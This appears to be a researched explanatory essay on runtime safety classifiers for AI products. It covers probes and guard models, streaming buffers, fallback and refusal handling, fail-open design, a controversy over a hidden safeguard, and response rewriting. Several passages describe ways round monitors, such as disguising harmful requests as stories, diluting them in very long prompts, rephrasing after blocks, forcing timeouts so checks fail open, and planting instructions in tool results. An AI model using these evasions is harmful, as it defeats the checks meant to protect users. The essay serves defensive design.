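Anthropic argues that probes are hard to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal activations. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on harmful requests that another model had disguised as stories. The probe they selected for further study missed 42% of these, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, when prompted to act as a classifier, missed 21%. Disguise can therefore defeat a probe, but the result does not show that Anthropic's is equally weak, because the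 Gemini probes read only prompts and cybersecurity is an especially difficult subject.

Long prompts caused another failure. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens diluted the few harmful ones. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected used the highest average score from any ten-token window and missed only 3%. Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute.

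Judging a text by its highest score can cause false alarms, since a longer text has more chances to produce a high score. A simple linear probe that used the peak of a moving average wrongly flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts. Anthropic's system also uses peaks, but its training loss penalises false peaks, and a second classifier checks what it flags.

Kramár and colleagues' own cascade uses two thresholds. The system accepts the probe's classification when the score is above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and sends only the prompts that score in between to a language model. A version that sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. This design uses less compute than one that passes on every high score, because it doesn't send the obvious attacks to the language model. But nothing corrects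 the probe's mistakes outside the middle range, so the design suits a company that can tolerate some mistaken blocks.

### Guard models that anyone can run

The tutor company cannot download Anthropic's classifiers, but it can download an open guard model, such as Llama Guard or one of its successors. HaloGuard 2.0, from Astroware AI, is one of the newest. It reads the prompt and the response and scores each response token as it arrives (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026, *HaloGuard 2.0*). Its design resembles that of a probe, but the activations come from its own small language model, which has 0.8 billion parameters.

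HaloGuard flags a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens each score at least 0.70. A score of 0.72 followed by 0.75 would trigger it, but a score of 0.90 between two low ones would not. The single-token threshold lets it catch harmful answers only a few words long, which a rule that averages scores over many tokens could miss.

Developers usually report a guard's accuracy as an F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of harmful outputs that are flagged, and it reaches 100 only if both are perfect. The table shows F1 scores on responses. Lenin and colleagues measured the scores for their own guards and compiled the others from earlier reports. The English column averages six benchmarks, and the multilingual column covers one benchmark in 17 languages.

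| Guard | What it scores | Languages | English F1 | Multilingual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 (0.8B) | Each token | English | 83.6 | – |
| HaloGuard 2.0-Poly (0.8B) | Each token | 17 | – | 83.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (4B) | Each token | 119 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (4B) | Complete response | 119 | 83.6 | 78.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (7B) | Complete response | 17 | 72.9 | 74.1 |

Qwen3Guard, from the Qwen team at the Chinese developer Alibaba, is less accurate when it checks a response as it streams. At each of the three available sizes, the version that scores tokens as they are generated does about 2.5 to 3 points worse in English than the version that waits for the complete response.

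HaloGuard 2.0 seems to avoid this loss, but its score is probably somewhat too high. Lenin and colleagues chose its thresholds on the same benchmarks they used to score it. When they chose the thresholds on one half of the data and tested on the other, the score fell only to 83.3. But they also studied the guard's mistakes on these benchmarks and generated new training examples to correct them. They removed near-copies of the test items, but the training still targeted the kinds of errors that the benchmarks measure.

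Even at face value, a score of 83.6 is far too low for a guard to block answers unaided. HaloGuard missed 19.5% of the harmful responses in the English benchmarks and flagged 14.3% of the harmless ones. About half of the benchmark responses are harmful. If one response in 1,000 were harmful in use and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of the guard's flags would be correct. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false flags because the benchmarks contain many difficult cases, but the tutor company would have to measure the rate on its own pupils' questions.

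**Scoring the prompt instead of the response.** Lenin and colleagues found that an early version of their guard could do well by scoring the prompt and largely ignoring the response, because 98% of the harmful responses in their first set of training data were harmful from the first token. To test for this, they gave the guard 332 pairs of responses, each with one harmful and one harmless response to the same prompt. The guard flagged the harmful response alone in only 13.9% of the pairs, and flagged both responses or neither in the rest.

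They then trained a copy of the guard on matched pairs and averaged its parameters with those of the original. This raised the English F1 from 72.8 to 83.6. In an earlier round of this work, however, the averaged guard caught 47.6% of the answers that turned harmful partway through, while the copy alone caught 72.6%. A company that cares most about stopping such answers might do better with a guard that has a lower F1.

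The multilingual HaloGuard performs unevenly across languages, scoring 87.1 in English, 73.9 in Thai and 64.2 in Hindi. It misses 22.2% of harmful responses in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English, so an average over 17 languages would be a poor guide to its performance in a tutoring product sold in India. It also flags a response only after three high-scoring tokens in a row, so it cannot flag a response of one or two tokens.

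Safety benchmarks differ on what counts as unsafe. To handle this, the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. Strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. In strict mode, the largest Qwen3Guard-Gen scores 91.4 on prompts from the Aegis benchmark and 68.8 on prompts from OpenAI's. In loose mode, it scores 76.0 and 81.3. The report's average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode for each benchmark, but a deployed guard has to use one mode without knowing which benchmark its traffic resembles. Using strict mode for every benchmark gives an average of 86.2.

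Benchmark labels are also sometimes wrong. When Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of HaloGuard, they attributed 19.4% at least partly to mistakes in the benchmarks. Small differences in F1 are therefore a weak reason to choose one guard over another.

Most open guard models are trained on chats. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) point out in *AgentRedBench* that these guards may miss malicious instructions in an email or document that a model retrieves with a tool. They built a guard that checks tool results before the model reads them. It has only 142 million parameters and takes about 39 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. In their tests, it cut the attack success rate by 75 to 77 percentage points, but they had trained it on attacks produced by the same benchmark. Because it looks for planted instructions, it complements rather than replaces a guard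 on the model's answers.

### What a developer without access to activations can copy

A company that uses a model through the developer's service normally receives only text. It can still write rules, generate examples, score prompts and responses together, smooth the scores and run two classifiers in a cascade. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a cascade of external classifiers uses about eight times as much compute as one that starts with a probe, but still much less than running one large classifier on everything.

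The company cannot use a probe as a first stage that adds almost no computing cost, and it loses the different information about the exchange that a probe provides. It could run a second, open-weight model to obtain activations, but it would have to pay for that model. However, an external guard keeps working when the company changes its main model, whereas a probe depends on one model's activations and has to be retrained.

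A company that hosts an open-weight model itself can read all of its activations. *Kelp* (2025) describes a detector that reads them during generation without changing the model. *PGuard* (2026) adds a cascade much like Anthropic's, in which a detector scores every token and passes only flagged content to an external guard, which reasons about the case. *NExT-Guard* (2026) converts an existing guard for complete responses into a streaming one, without further training, by monitoring signals inside the guard. Because it needs no access to the main model, the tutor company could use it with a model it reaches only as a service.

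Uber's system for its customer-facing assistants relies on text alone. It uses written descriptions of what the assistant should and should not do to check each request before the assistant acts and each response before the user sees it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system approved 4.7% of the cases it should have stopped, compared with 25.0% for a general language model used as a guard. The same team built the system and the benchmark, so an outside test might be less favourable. The approach suits companies like the tutor firm, whose own rules are often narrower than the model developer's.

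### Showing text at once or holding it back

A system can stop generating a response once it is flagged, but the user may already have read part of it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a choice between holding back the response until the check is finished, which adds delay, and showing tokens before the decision is final, which risks exposing harmful ones.

Suppose the tutor's model writes 50 tokens a second and an answer has 500 tokens. If the system holds back the complete answer, the pupil waits ten seconds for the first word. Holding back only the latest 25 tokens adds half a second. If an answer turns harmful at token 200 and the classifier flags it at token 220, none of the harmful text reaches the pupil. If the flag comes at token 240, the pupil has already received about 15 harmful tokens.

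The buffer has to be longer than the classifier's usual delay in detecting harm. Smoothing increases this delay, because the harmful tokens have to outweigh the harmless ones before them. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for any policy that allows no leaks.

The classifier also has to keep up with the model. HaloGuard's advertised time of 0.37 milliseconds per token is an average over 64 responses that it processes at the same time. Each response still gets a new score only about every 24 milliseconds, so the guard can keep up with a model that writes up to about 42 tokens a second. It would gradually fall behind the tutor's faster model unless the company optimised the software or held the text back.

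Several recent designs check text during generation, before releasing it to the user. *SentGuard* (2026) checks each complete sentence while the model continues writing, and releases it only if it passes. The paper argues that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks every token before releasing it, using signals from several layers and only 16 million trainable parameters. Checking whole sentences makes text appear in bursts, but it probably gives the classifier more information for each decision.

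Neither design has access to text the model has not yet written, and *FreoStream* (2026) attributes many false alarms on sensitive but harmless text to this missing context. For example, a history answer that opens with a description of a gas attack may look dangerous until the next sentence explains how the survivors were treated. *Predict, Don't React* proposes a guard that forecasts from an answer's opening whether the rest will be harmful. This can stop an answer before any harmful text appears, but a wrong forecast can cut off an answer that would have stayed harmless.

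Holding back the complete response, as Uber does, avoids this guesswork and works well for short answers. It does not help if the assistant has already acted, for example by sending a message, because Uber's output check reads only the final response. For a tutor that only writes text, the company could vary the delay by subject, for example by holding back complete answers about toxic chemicals and streaming everything else, since a pupil gains very little from seeing two sentences of a forbidden essay.

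## Blocking a response or handing the request to another model

When a classifier flags an exchange, the system can block the whole answer, stop partway through it, or pass the request to another model. Blocking the whole answer is safest because the user receives none of the flagged content. It is also harshest on people with ordinary requests, because if the classifier wrongly flags the pupil's question about insecticides, she gets no answer.

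If a system stops a streamed answer partway, the user is left with a fragment, which can itself be dangerous. For example, if the tutor's answer about cleaning products stops after naming two that react, the pupil may never see the warning not to mix them. The application should replace the fragment with a notice, although she may already have read it.

Falling back to a less capable model at least gives the user an answer. This works well when the danger comes from the stronger model's unusual abilities. For example, the model behind Fable 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, so an attacker gains much less from Opus. Fallback is a poor way to handle a request for a nerve agent recipe if the weaker model can also produce one, unless that model has good safeguards.

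Handing a request to a weaker model may reduce performance by more than the average difference between the two models suggests. Anthropic tested its models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks. Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without some of its safeguards, scored 88%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and switched to Opus 4.8 for the rest of the task in 20.9% of its attempts. Opus alone scored 82.7%, 5.3 points below Mythos. Losing 5.3 points on about a fifth of attempts would lower the average by only 1.1 points, but Fable scored 3.7 points below Mythos. Perhaps Opus is especially weak at the tasks that trigger the safeguards, or changing models during a task causes problems. With so few tasks, some of the difference could also be chance.

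### What the application receives

Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* describes what the tutor company's software would receive if it used Claude. A blocked request returns status code 200, the web's standard code for success, and the response's stop reason field contains the word "refusal".

Another field usually gives one of five categories: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and other harms. This field can be empty, so the software should check the stop reason instead. If the classifier fired before any output, the response contains no text. If it fired later, the response may contain partial text, which Anthropic tells developers to discard.

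Suppose a teacher sets homework on pesticides, and the classifier blocks 300 of the day's 10,000 questions. If the company's dashboard counts only error codes, it will show no errors, even though those questions got no usable answer. Batch jobs, which process many requests together, are just as easy to misread because they label blocked requests "succeeded".

After a block, the application has to remove or reword the flagged turn, or clear the conversation history, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. Otherwise the flagged text stays in the conversation and causes further refusals, so a pupil who next asked for the boiling point of water could still get no answer.

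A refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text, such as a sentence explaining that the model won't help, so software that checks only the stop reason will treat it as an answer. Automatic fallback doesn't start either, because only a classifier block triggers it. Software written when Fable 5 was launched may handle these refusals incorrectly, because the launch guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), stated that both kinds of refusal had the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's later documentation contradicts this.

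| What happened | What the application receives | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocked the exchange | Code 200, stop reason "refusal" | Discard partial text, then try another model or notify the user |
| The model itself declined | Code 200, ordinary text | Show the text and let the user rephrase |
| The request failed an input check | Error code 400 | Correct the request |
| The service was overloaded | An error code | Try again later |

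### Setting up a fallback

In Claude's own apps, fallback is automatic and the user sees a notice. Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API have to ask for it. They can choose "default", which selects the model Anthropic recommends for the category of the refusal, or list up to three models to try in order. Some categories have no recommended fallback. For example, if a prompt asks Claude to reproduce its private reasoning, Anthropic advises the developer to change the prompt.

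If the answer is streaming, the second model continues from the first model's partial text. The application keeps that text, so the pupil still sees whatever reached her screen before the flag. A company that cannot accept this can request complete answers instead of streamed ones. The system then discards the partial text, and the second model starts the answer from the beginning.

The permitted fallback models depend on which model refused. The table combines information from the guide and Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, a page on the cost of retries.

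| Model that refused | Models that can take over automatically |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | None |

In late November 2026, the guide did not yet cover Fable 5.2, which was released on 9 November. Developers can look up a model's permitted fallbacks through the Claude API.

Whether automatic fallback is available also depends on the cloud platform. It is in beta on the Claude API and on the version of Google Cloud's Claude service that Anthropic runs. At launch, Bricken and colleagues also listed Claude Platform on AWS, but the current guide does not, so a company using that platform should test whether the feature still works. On Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and the version of Google Cloud's service that Google runs, the customer's own software has to send the retry. Anthropic's software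 libraries include a component that does this, and it also works for Haiku 5.5. Batch jobs have no automatic fallback on any platform.

Retrying a long conversation on another model can cost extra because the second model cannot reuse the calculations stored for the first. Anthropic refunds the extra cost on most models if the retry arrives within five minutes. Developers who use its libraries get the refund automatically.

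Developers also have to request fallback in every call to the model. Bricken and colleagues warn that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and leave the setting out. If the tutor's "try again" button has this fault, a pupil whose question was blocked will be blocked again after clicking it. If an application runs several AI agents, developers have to set up fallback for each one.

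To catch such faults, Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alert when the counts diverge. After one fallback, Anthropic's system sends later questions in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. These answers add to the fallback count without a new refusal, so the company running the tutor should exclude them from the comparison. If its software records 300 refusals and 280 fallback answers, and 50 of those answers came without a new refusal, 70 questions went unanswered. Comparing the raw counts would give a figure of only 20.

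With this routing, one false positive can also leave a pupil with the weaker model for the rest of her homework. The system avoids repeatedly trying a model that would probably refuse again, but the pupil gets worse answers even to questions the stronger model would have answered.

### When the safeguard itself fails

Sometimes the classifier gives no result because its server has crashed or the check has taken too long. The company has to decide in advance what the application will do in that case. A system that fails closed treats the missing result as a block, which stops service for the affected users. A system that fails open lets the exchange through unchecked.

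Suppose the tutor's check fails at random on 0.1% of its 10,000 daily questions. Failing closed would leave those ten questions a day unanswered. Failing open would let them through unchecked, and if one question in 100,000 is harmful, a harmful one would get through this way about once in 27 years. On these figures, failing open looks clearly better.

However, an attacker may be able to cause failures deliberately. If she discovers that very long prompts make the check time out, she can use them every time, and a system that fails open will check none of her requests. For content as dangerous as nerve agent recipes, the company should therefore fail closed, even though the tutor would then go offline whenever the classifier did. It could reasonably fail open on its rule against ghostwritten essays, where a few misses do little harm.

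A cascade makes failing closed less disruptive. In the Anthropic system that uses a probe as its first stage, only about 5.5% of exchanges reach the second. If the second stage broke, the system could block those exchanges and serve the rest normally. Another option is to send requests to a less capable model until the check works again, if that model is safe enough to run without it.

In August 2026 Anthropic introduced inference hooks for organisations on its Claude Enterprise plan, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. The feature holds each prompt it covers until the customer's security server allows or denies it, and the customer can configure what happens if the server fails.

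If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, Anthropic's system returns the original refusal and names a model that the application can try directly. This keeps the flagged content from the user but leaves them without an answer, so a company that expects many fallbacks needs enough capacity on the fallback model.

### The dispute over limits users could not see

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of the model's safeguards gave users no sign that it had been triggered. It covered work on the most advanced ("frontier") language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card.

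*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the paragraph, which Anthropic has since replaced. For these requests, the safeguard would make Fable 5 less effective by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or applying a small set of extra trained parameters. It would not fall back to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

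Weakening a model in this way can have side effects. In the system card, Anthropic reported that early prototypes of the method caused repeated reasoning failures and what it called apparent distress in the model. It found no increase in apparent distress with the version it released.

Anthropic restricted this work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic gave a separate reason for hiding the restriction in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

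This reasoning is sensible but incomplete. An attacker who sees a block knows that her wording failed, and she can keep rephrasing until one works. A developer may need a wide safety margin to withstand that. A narrower safeguard can last longer if attackers don't get this feedback.

Critics objected within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret loss of access to a leading model "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

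There is a strong case for telling users when a safeguard has intervened. A researcher who gets a weak answer needs to know whether a safeguard caused it or the model lacks the ability. Otherwise she may abandon a good idea or publish a test score that understates what the model can do. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the worry about test scores among other objections. Secrecy also causes distrust well beyond the 0.03% of traffic affected, because anyone who gets a poor answer about machine learning has reason to wonder whether it was deliberate.

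Telling users when a safeguard acts also lets outsiders find mistakes. The writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and saw a visible safeguard send the question to a weaker model. He could report the error, and Fable soon answered the same question normally. If the safeguard had been hidden, he might have thought the answer came from Fable, and nobody outside Anthropic could have checked its claim of very few false positives.

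Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

Later evidence suggests this drawback of giving notice was modest or short-lived. By September, Anthropic listed frontier model development among the categories with few false positives. However, it has not published the rate, and the number may be low partly because few people do this work.

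Anthropic has also made probing a visible safeguard more expensive. Since 24 September it has charged for blocks in this category even when the model has produced no output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge is probably too small to stop a determined attacker, since 10,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100 at Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens. Researchers also pay it when the classifier blocks their harmless requests by mistake.

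Making the safeguard visible left open whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company had legitimate reasons for the restriction and that the serious mistake was keeping it secret. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while denying that use to others. He expected the frontier to keep advancing and the imbalance of power to grow.

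Anthropic kept the restriction, citing its terms of service and national security, including wanting to prevent foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Howard's objection still applies now that the restriction is visible, but researchers who encounter it know to take their work to another model.

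## Rewriting a response before the user sees it

Blocking a response discards all of it, even if only one sentence is at fault. Rewriting changes the draft instead, so the user still gets the parts that were fine. But the rewrite can keep the old fault or introduce a new one.

Suppose the company with the chemistry tutor also runs an assistant that answers parents' questions about their accounts. A parent who paid for a year's subscription six weeks ago asks for her money back, and the assistant drafts this answer:

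> You can get a full refund at any time in the first year. Call Maria in billing on 555-0142 and she will arrange it.

Both sentences are faulty. The company gives refunds only within 30 days of payment, and the number is Maria's private mobile, which the model found in an internal note.

### Four ways to change the draft

The simplest method masks particular kinds of text. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a filter that detects about 30 types of personal data and replaces each item with a tag such as {NAME}, according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*. Customers can add their own patterns, such as booking numbers. The parent would read "Call {NAME} in billing on {PHONE}", but the false promise of a "full refund" would stay, because its wording doesn't show that it is false. The filter can mask only sensitive information, and it blocks other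 harmful content and substitutes a fixed message, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

The second method is to replace the response with a fixed message that the company wrote in advance, such as "I can't answer this here. Please contact our support team." This removes both faults and cannot add new ones, but the parent learns nothing about her refund.

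In the third method, a corrector model edits the draft and keeps whatever is right. Microsoft sells a feature that corrects factual errors by comparing a draft with documents the customer supplies. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a support assistant gives an interest rate of 5%, and the feature changes it to the 4.5% in the document. Microsoft still labels the feature a preview and has optimised it only for English. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports Microsoft's warning that the feature does not guarantee perfect accuracy.

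The fourth method discards the draft and generates a new one, with the detected fault as feedback. *RAIL Guard* (2026) describes a system that tells the model which of eight standards a draft failed and why. Without that information, a second attempt could easily repeat the refund promise. Regeneration can also fix an answer that is wrong throughout, but if only part of the draft is wrong, the new one may lose the sound sentences. It is the only real remedy for a needless refusal, which contains nothing to edit. *RISA* (2026) notes that a system can replace a harmful answer with a refusal, but to undo a needless refusal it depends on the original model writing a good answer.

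### The rewriting loop

Editing and regeneration both need a second check, because the new text may be no better than the old. The whole procedure is a loop:

1. Hold the complete draft back from the user.
2. Run every detector on it, and release it if none fires.
3. If the fault is of a kind that the company never edits, block the draft.
4. Otherwise edit or regenerate it, giving the model the detected fault and the relevant source text.
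5. Run every detector on the new version, including those that did not fire before.
6. Release the new version if it passes. If it fails, return to step 4, and after a fixed number of tries, block it and show the fixed message.

The company could test the refund promise with AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, which compare an answer with a policy written as logical rules. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* explains that the service translates an exchange into conditions and claims. Here the condition is that the parent paid 42 days ago, the claim is that she can have a refund, and the rule allows refunds only within 30 days. The service returns the result "invalid" and the rule that the claim contradicts. It does not change or block the answer, so the company's own software has to request a rewrite and validate the new version. If several rewrites fail, AWS recommends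 blocking the answer and returning a fallback message.

Suppose the first rewrite gives the 30-day limit correctly but adds "I can make an exception for you," so it fails the check again. The second rewrite passes, with text explaining that the parent is past the limit but can still cancel next year's renewal. The masking filter should run on this version too, because any rewrite could put Maria's number back in.

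If the parent had not said when she paid, the promise could be true or false. For such cases, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks rewriting chatbot reference implementation* describes a sample program that lets the model ask the user up to five questions before it tries again, which is better than guessing a date.

A "valid" result covers only the claims that the service translated into logic, so an answer can pass with an unchecked promise in it. The service can also skip the check entirely if the company's software doesn't tag the text for checking. Some types of request then succeed without an error, and the only sign of the skipped check is a usage count of zero.

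The checker also needs access to the refund policy. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) presents a system for small language models in which a final check decides whether to release each answer. Withholding the retrieved evidence from that check reduced its accuracy from 96.0% to 69.5%.

### How many faults get through

Suppose the detectors find faults in 1,000 drafts. The editor repairs 90% of them, which leaves 100, and the second check catches 80% of those. The share that reaches users is:

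**(1 − 0.90) × (1 − 0.80) = 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%**

Of 1,000 faults that the first check catches, 20 still get through after rewriting. If the check catches 95% of faulty drafts, then out of every 1,000, 50 go out unchanged and 19 more get through after rewriting. Perfect rewriting would fix only those 19, so the company would gain more from improving the first check.

The 2% figure also depends on the second check catching leftover faults as often as it catches faults in general. It probably catches them less often. The leftovers are the faults that the editor failed to repair, often because it did not detect them, and models trained on similar text by similar methods tend to miss similar faults. If the editor and the checker are copies of one model, the checker will usually pass a promise that the editor classes as harmless. If the second check catches only 40% of the leftovers, 6%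 of detected faults get through instead of 2%.

Adding a check that works differently from the editor reduces this problem, and Anthropic combines a probe with a classifier for the same reason. The company in the example cannot use a probe, but it can search for phone numbers with a simple pattern and test refund terms against written rules, neither of which depends on how the editor reads text.

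Giving a checker more text can make it less reliable. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guard models with and without retrieved documents alongside the response they were judging. Adding the documents changed the verdict in 8.4% of cases on average. In 64% of a sample of 150 changed verdicts, the guard missed harmful content that it had flagged without the documents. Together with Zhou and colleagues' result, this suggests giving the checker the passage on refunds and little else.

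The number of retries also matters. If the company blocks the 80 drafts that fail the second check, 20 faults get through. If it retries them once at the same success rates, it blocks only about 6 drafts, and fewer than 2 extra faults get through. But these 80 drafts are the harder ones to fix, so the success rates may be lower. If the editor repaired only half of them and the check caught only half of the rest, 20 more faults would get through, doubling the total. If the system keeps retrying until a draft passes, it will eventually produce a faulty draft that the check misses, so one or two retries are probably enough.

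### What experiments have found

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known corrector model, now an old one, in *Aligner*. They trained small models on questions, original answers and corrected answers, teaching them first to copy answers unchanged and then to correct them, so that they would keep good text. They used the version with 7 billion parameters to correct 11 other models' answers to two sets of safety-related questions. On average, harmlessness improved by 23.8% and helpfulness by 21.9%. The paper's headline figure of 68.9% for helpfulness comes from separate tests of empathy and reasoning.

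The results behind this average varied widely between models. Harmlessness rose by 47.0% and 70.7% on the two sets for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, but by only 2.4% and 4.1% for Llama2-70B-Chat, which had extensive safety training. On one set, the corrector also made Llama 2's answers 6.6% less helpful. Today's models have far more safety training than Alpaca, so a general corrector would probably improve them less. A later version, *Stream Aligner* (2025), works one sentence at a time, copying good sentences and rewriting bad ones.

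*Sanitize Your Responses* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that repairs privacy leaks partway through an answer. The system holds back the latest tokens while a small classifier checks the model's activations. If the classifier flags a leak, the system deletes the held tokens, inserts an instruction to repair the answer, and has the same model continue from the text the user has already seen.

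They tried this on four open-weight models with three kinds of leak: private text in examples supplied with the prompt, personal traits a model could infer from someone's comments, and details from an earlier conversation. The table shows each method's average scores across the four models and includes two older methods in which a language model reviews the exchange. Lower scores are better for leaks, and higher scores are better for ordinary tasks.

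| Method | Leaks from examples | Inferred traits | Leaks from earlier conversations | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 48.3 | 45.0 | 28.8 | 43.4 |
| Self-Sanitize (Fu and colleagues) | 7.9 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 42.0 |
| Self-Defend | 10.4 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 18.4 |
| Self-Defense | 18.1 | 22.1 | 8.6 | 14.3 |

The last column matters as much as the others. On one model, Self-Defend cut leaks from examples to 0.09, but it also cut the score on ordinary tasks from 23.18 to 0.18, so it stopped nearly all useful answers too. Self-Sanitize avoided this and increased latency by only about 8%. However, the models date from 2023 and 2024. A company that receives only text also cannot use Self-Sanitize.

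The assumption that an editor repairs 90% of faults looks too high given a more recent test. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) covers replies that users could not use, for example because they mentioned something without explaining it. A second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, received the request, a record of the agent's work and the draft, and rewrote the draft once. Across 256 replies, the failure rate fell by less than a third, from 0.52 to 0.36. For Claude Opus 5 it fell from 0.72 to 0.47, and for GPT-5.6 Sol from 0.25 to 0.13. Unclear replies are a different problem from harmful ones, but the editor often failed to repair them even though it had all the information it needed.

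None of these experiments measured rewriting on live traffic, and there is no evidence from production. Slack, the workplace messaging company, says its safeguards may modify or block AI-generated content and that AI-written replies usually guide the user back to a safe topic, but it gives no figures for how often this happens or how well it works. AWS and Microsoft explain how to set up their features but don't report how often the corrections succeed.

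### Training a model to give the safe part itself

A developer can also train the model to write an acceptable partial answer, so there is no faulty draft to edit. OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way and described the method, safe-completion training, in August 2025.

Earlier OpenAI models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how fragile this approach was. The older o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a firework compound, but refused the same question when the wording was slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the specifications even when the wording was neutral, but it referred the user to safety standards and offered to draft questions for the supplier.

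The method first trains the model on examples of three responses: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn higher scores, then uses this reward:

**r = h × s**

Here *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, each between 0 and 1. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not instructions. With invented scores, detailed instructions might earn 1.0 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and an overview 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the overview. Because *h* also counts indirect help, a refusal that suggests a lawful alternative, for example, earns more than a curt one.

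Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the comparison between the matched models is better evidence of the training's effect.

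Safe completions avoid the delay of a second model, and the application can stream them normally. But the company can't change the behaviour without retraining, and the training would not have prevented the false refund promise, which was a factual error rather than help with something harmful. An intermediate method, *ALTSTEER* (2026), steers a model during generation so that its refusals include explanations and alternatives, without changing which requests it refuses.

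### How a rewrite goes wrong

Removing a detail does not always remove the information it gave. If the filter masks Maria's name but leaves "the only person in our Leeds billing office", anyone who knows the office can identify her. In one comparison by Fu and colleagues, a GPT-4-based tool removed identifying clues from people's comments before the models read them. The models still inferred personal traits correctly 18.2% of the time, down from 45.0%. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but masking clearly leaves some clues behind.

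An edit can also change what a true sentence means. In Microsoft's interest rate example, the user asks for the current rate. The source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024", but the corrected answer gives 4.5% without the date. If the rate has changed since then, the corrected answer is false, yet it matches the source closely enough to pass a check.

Replacing personal data with tags can easily break code and structured data. AWS's filter detects personal data in code as well as prose, including in variable names, and a tag in the middle of a program can stop the program from running. A form that expects digits will reject {PHONE}. The application should parse or run the edited version before releasing it. The filter also does not check what the model passes to tools, so if the assistant sent Maria's number to a program that writes emails, the number would go out unmasked.

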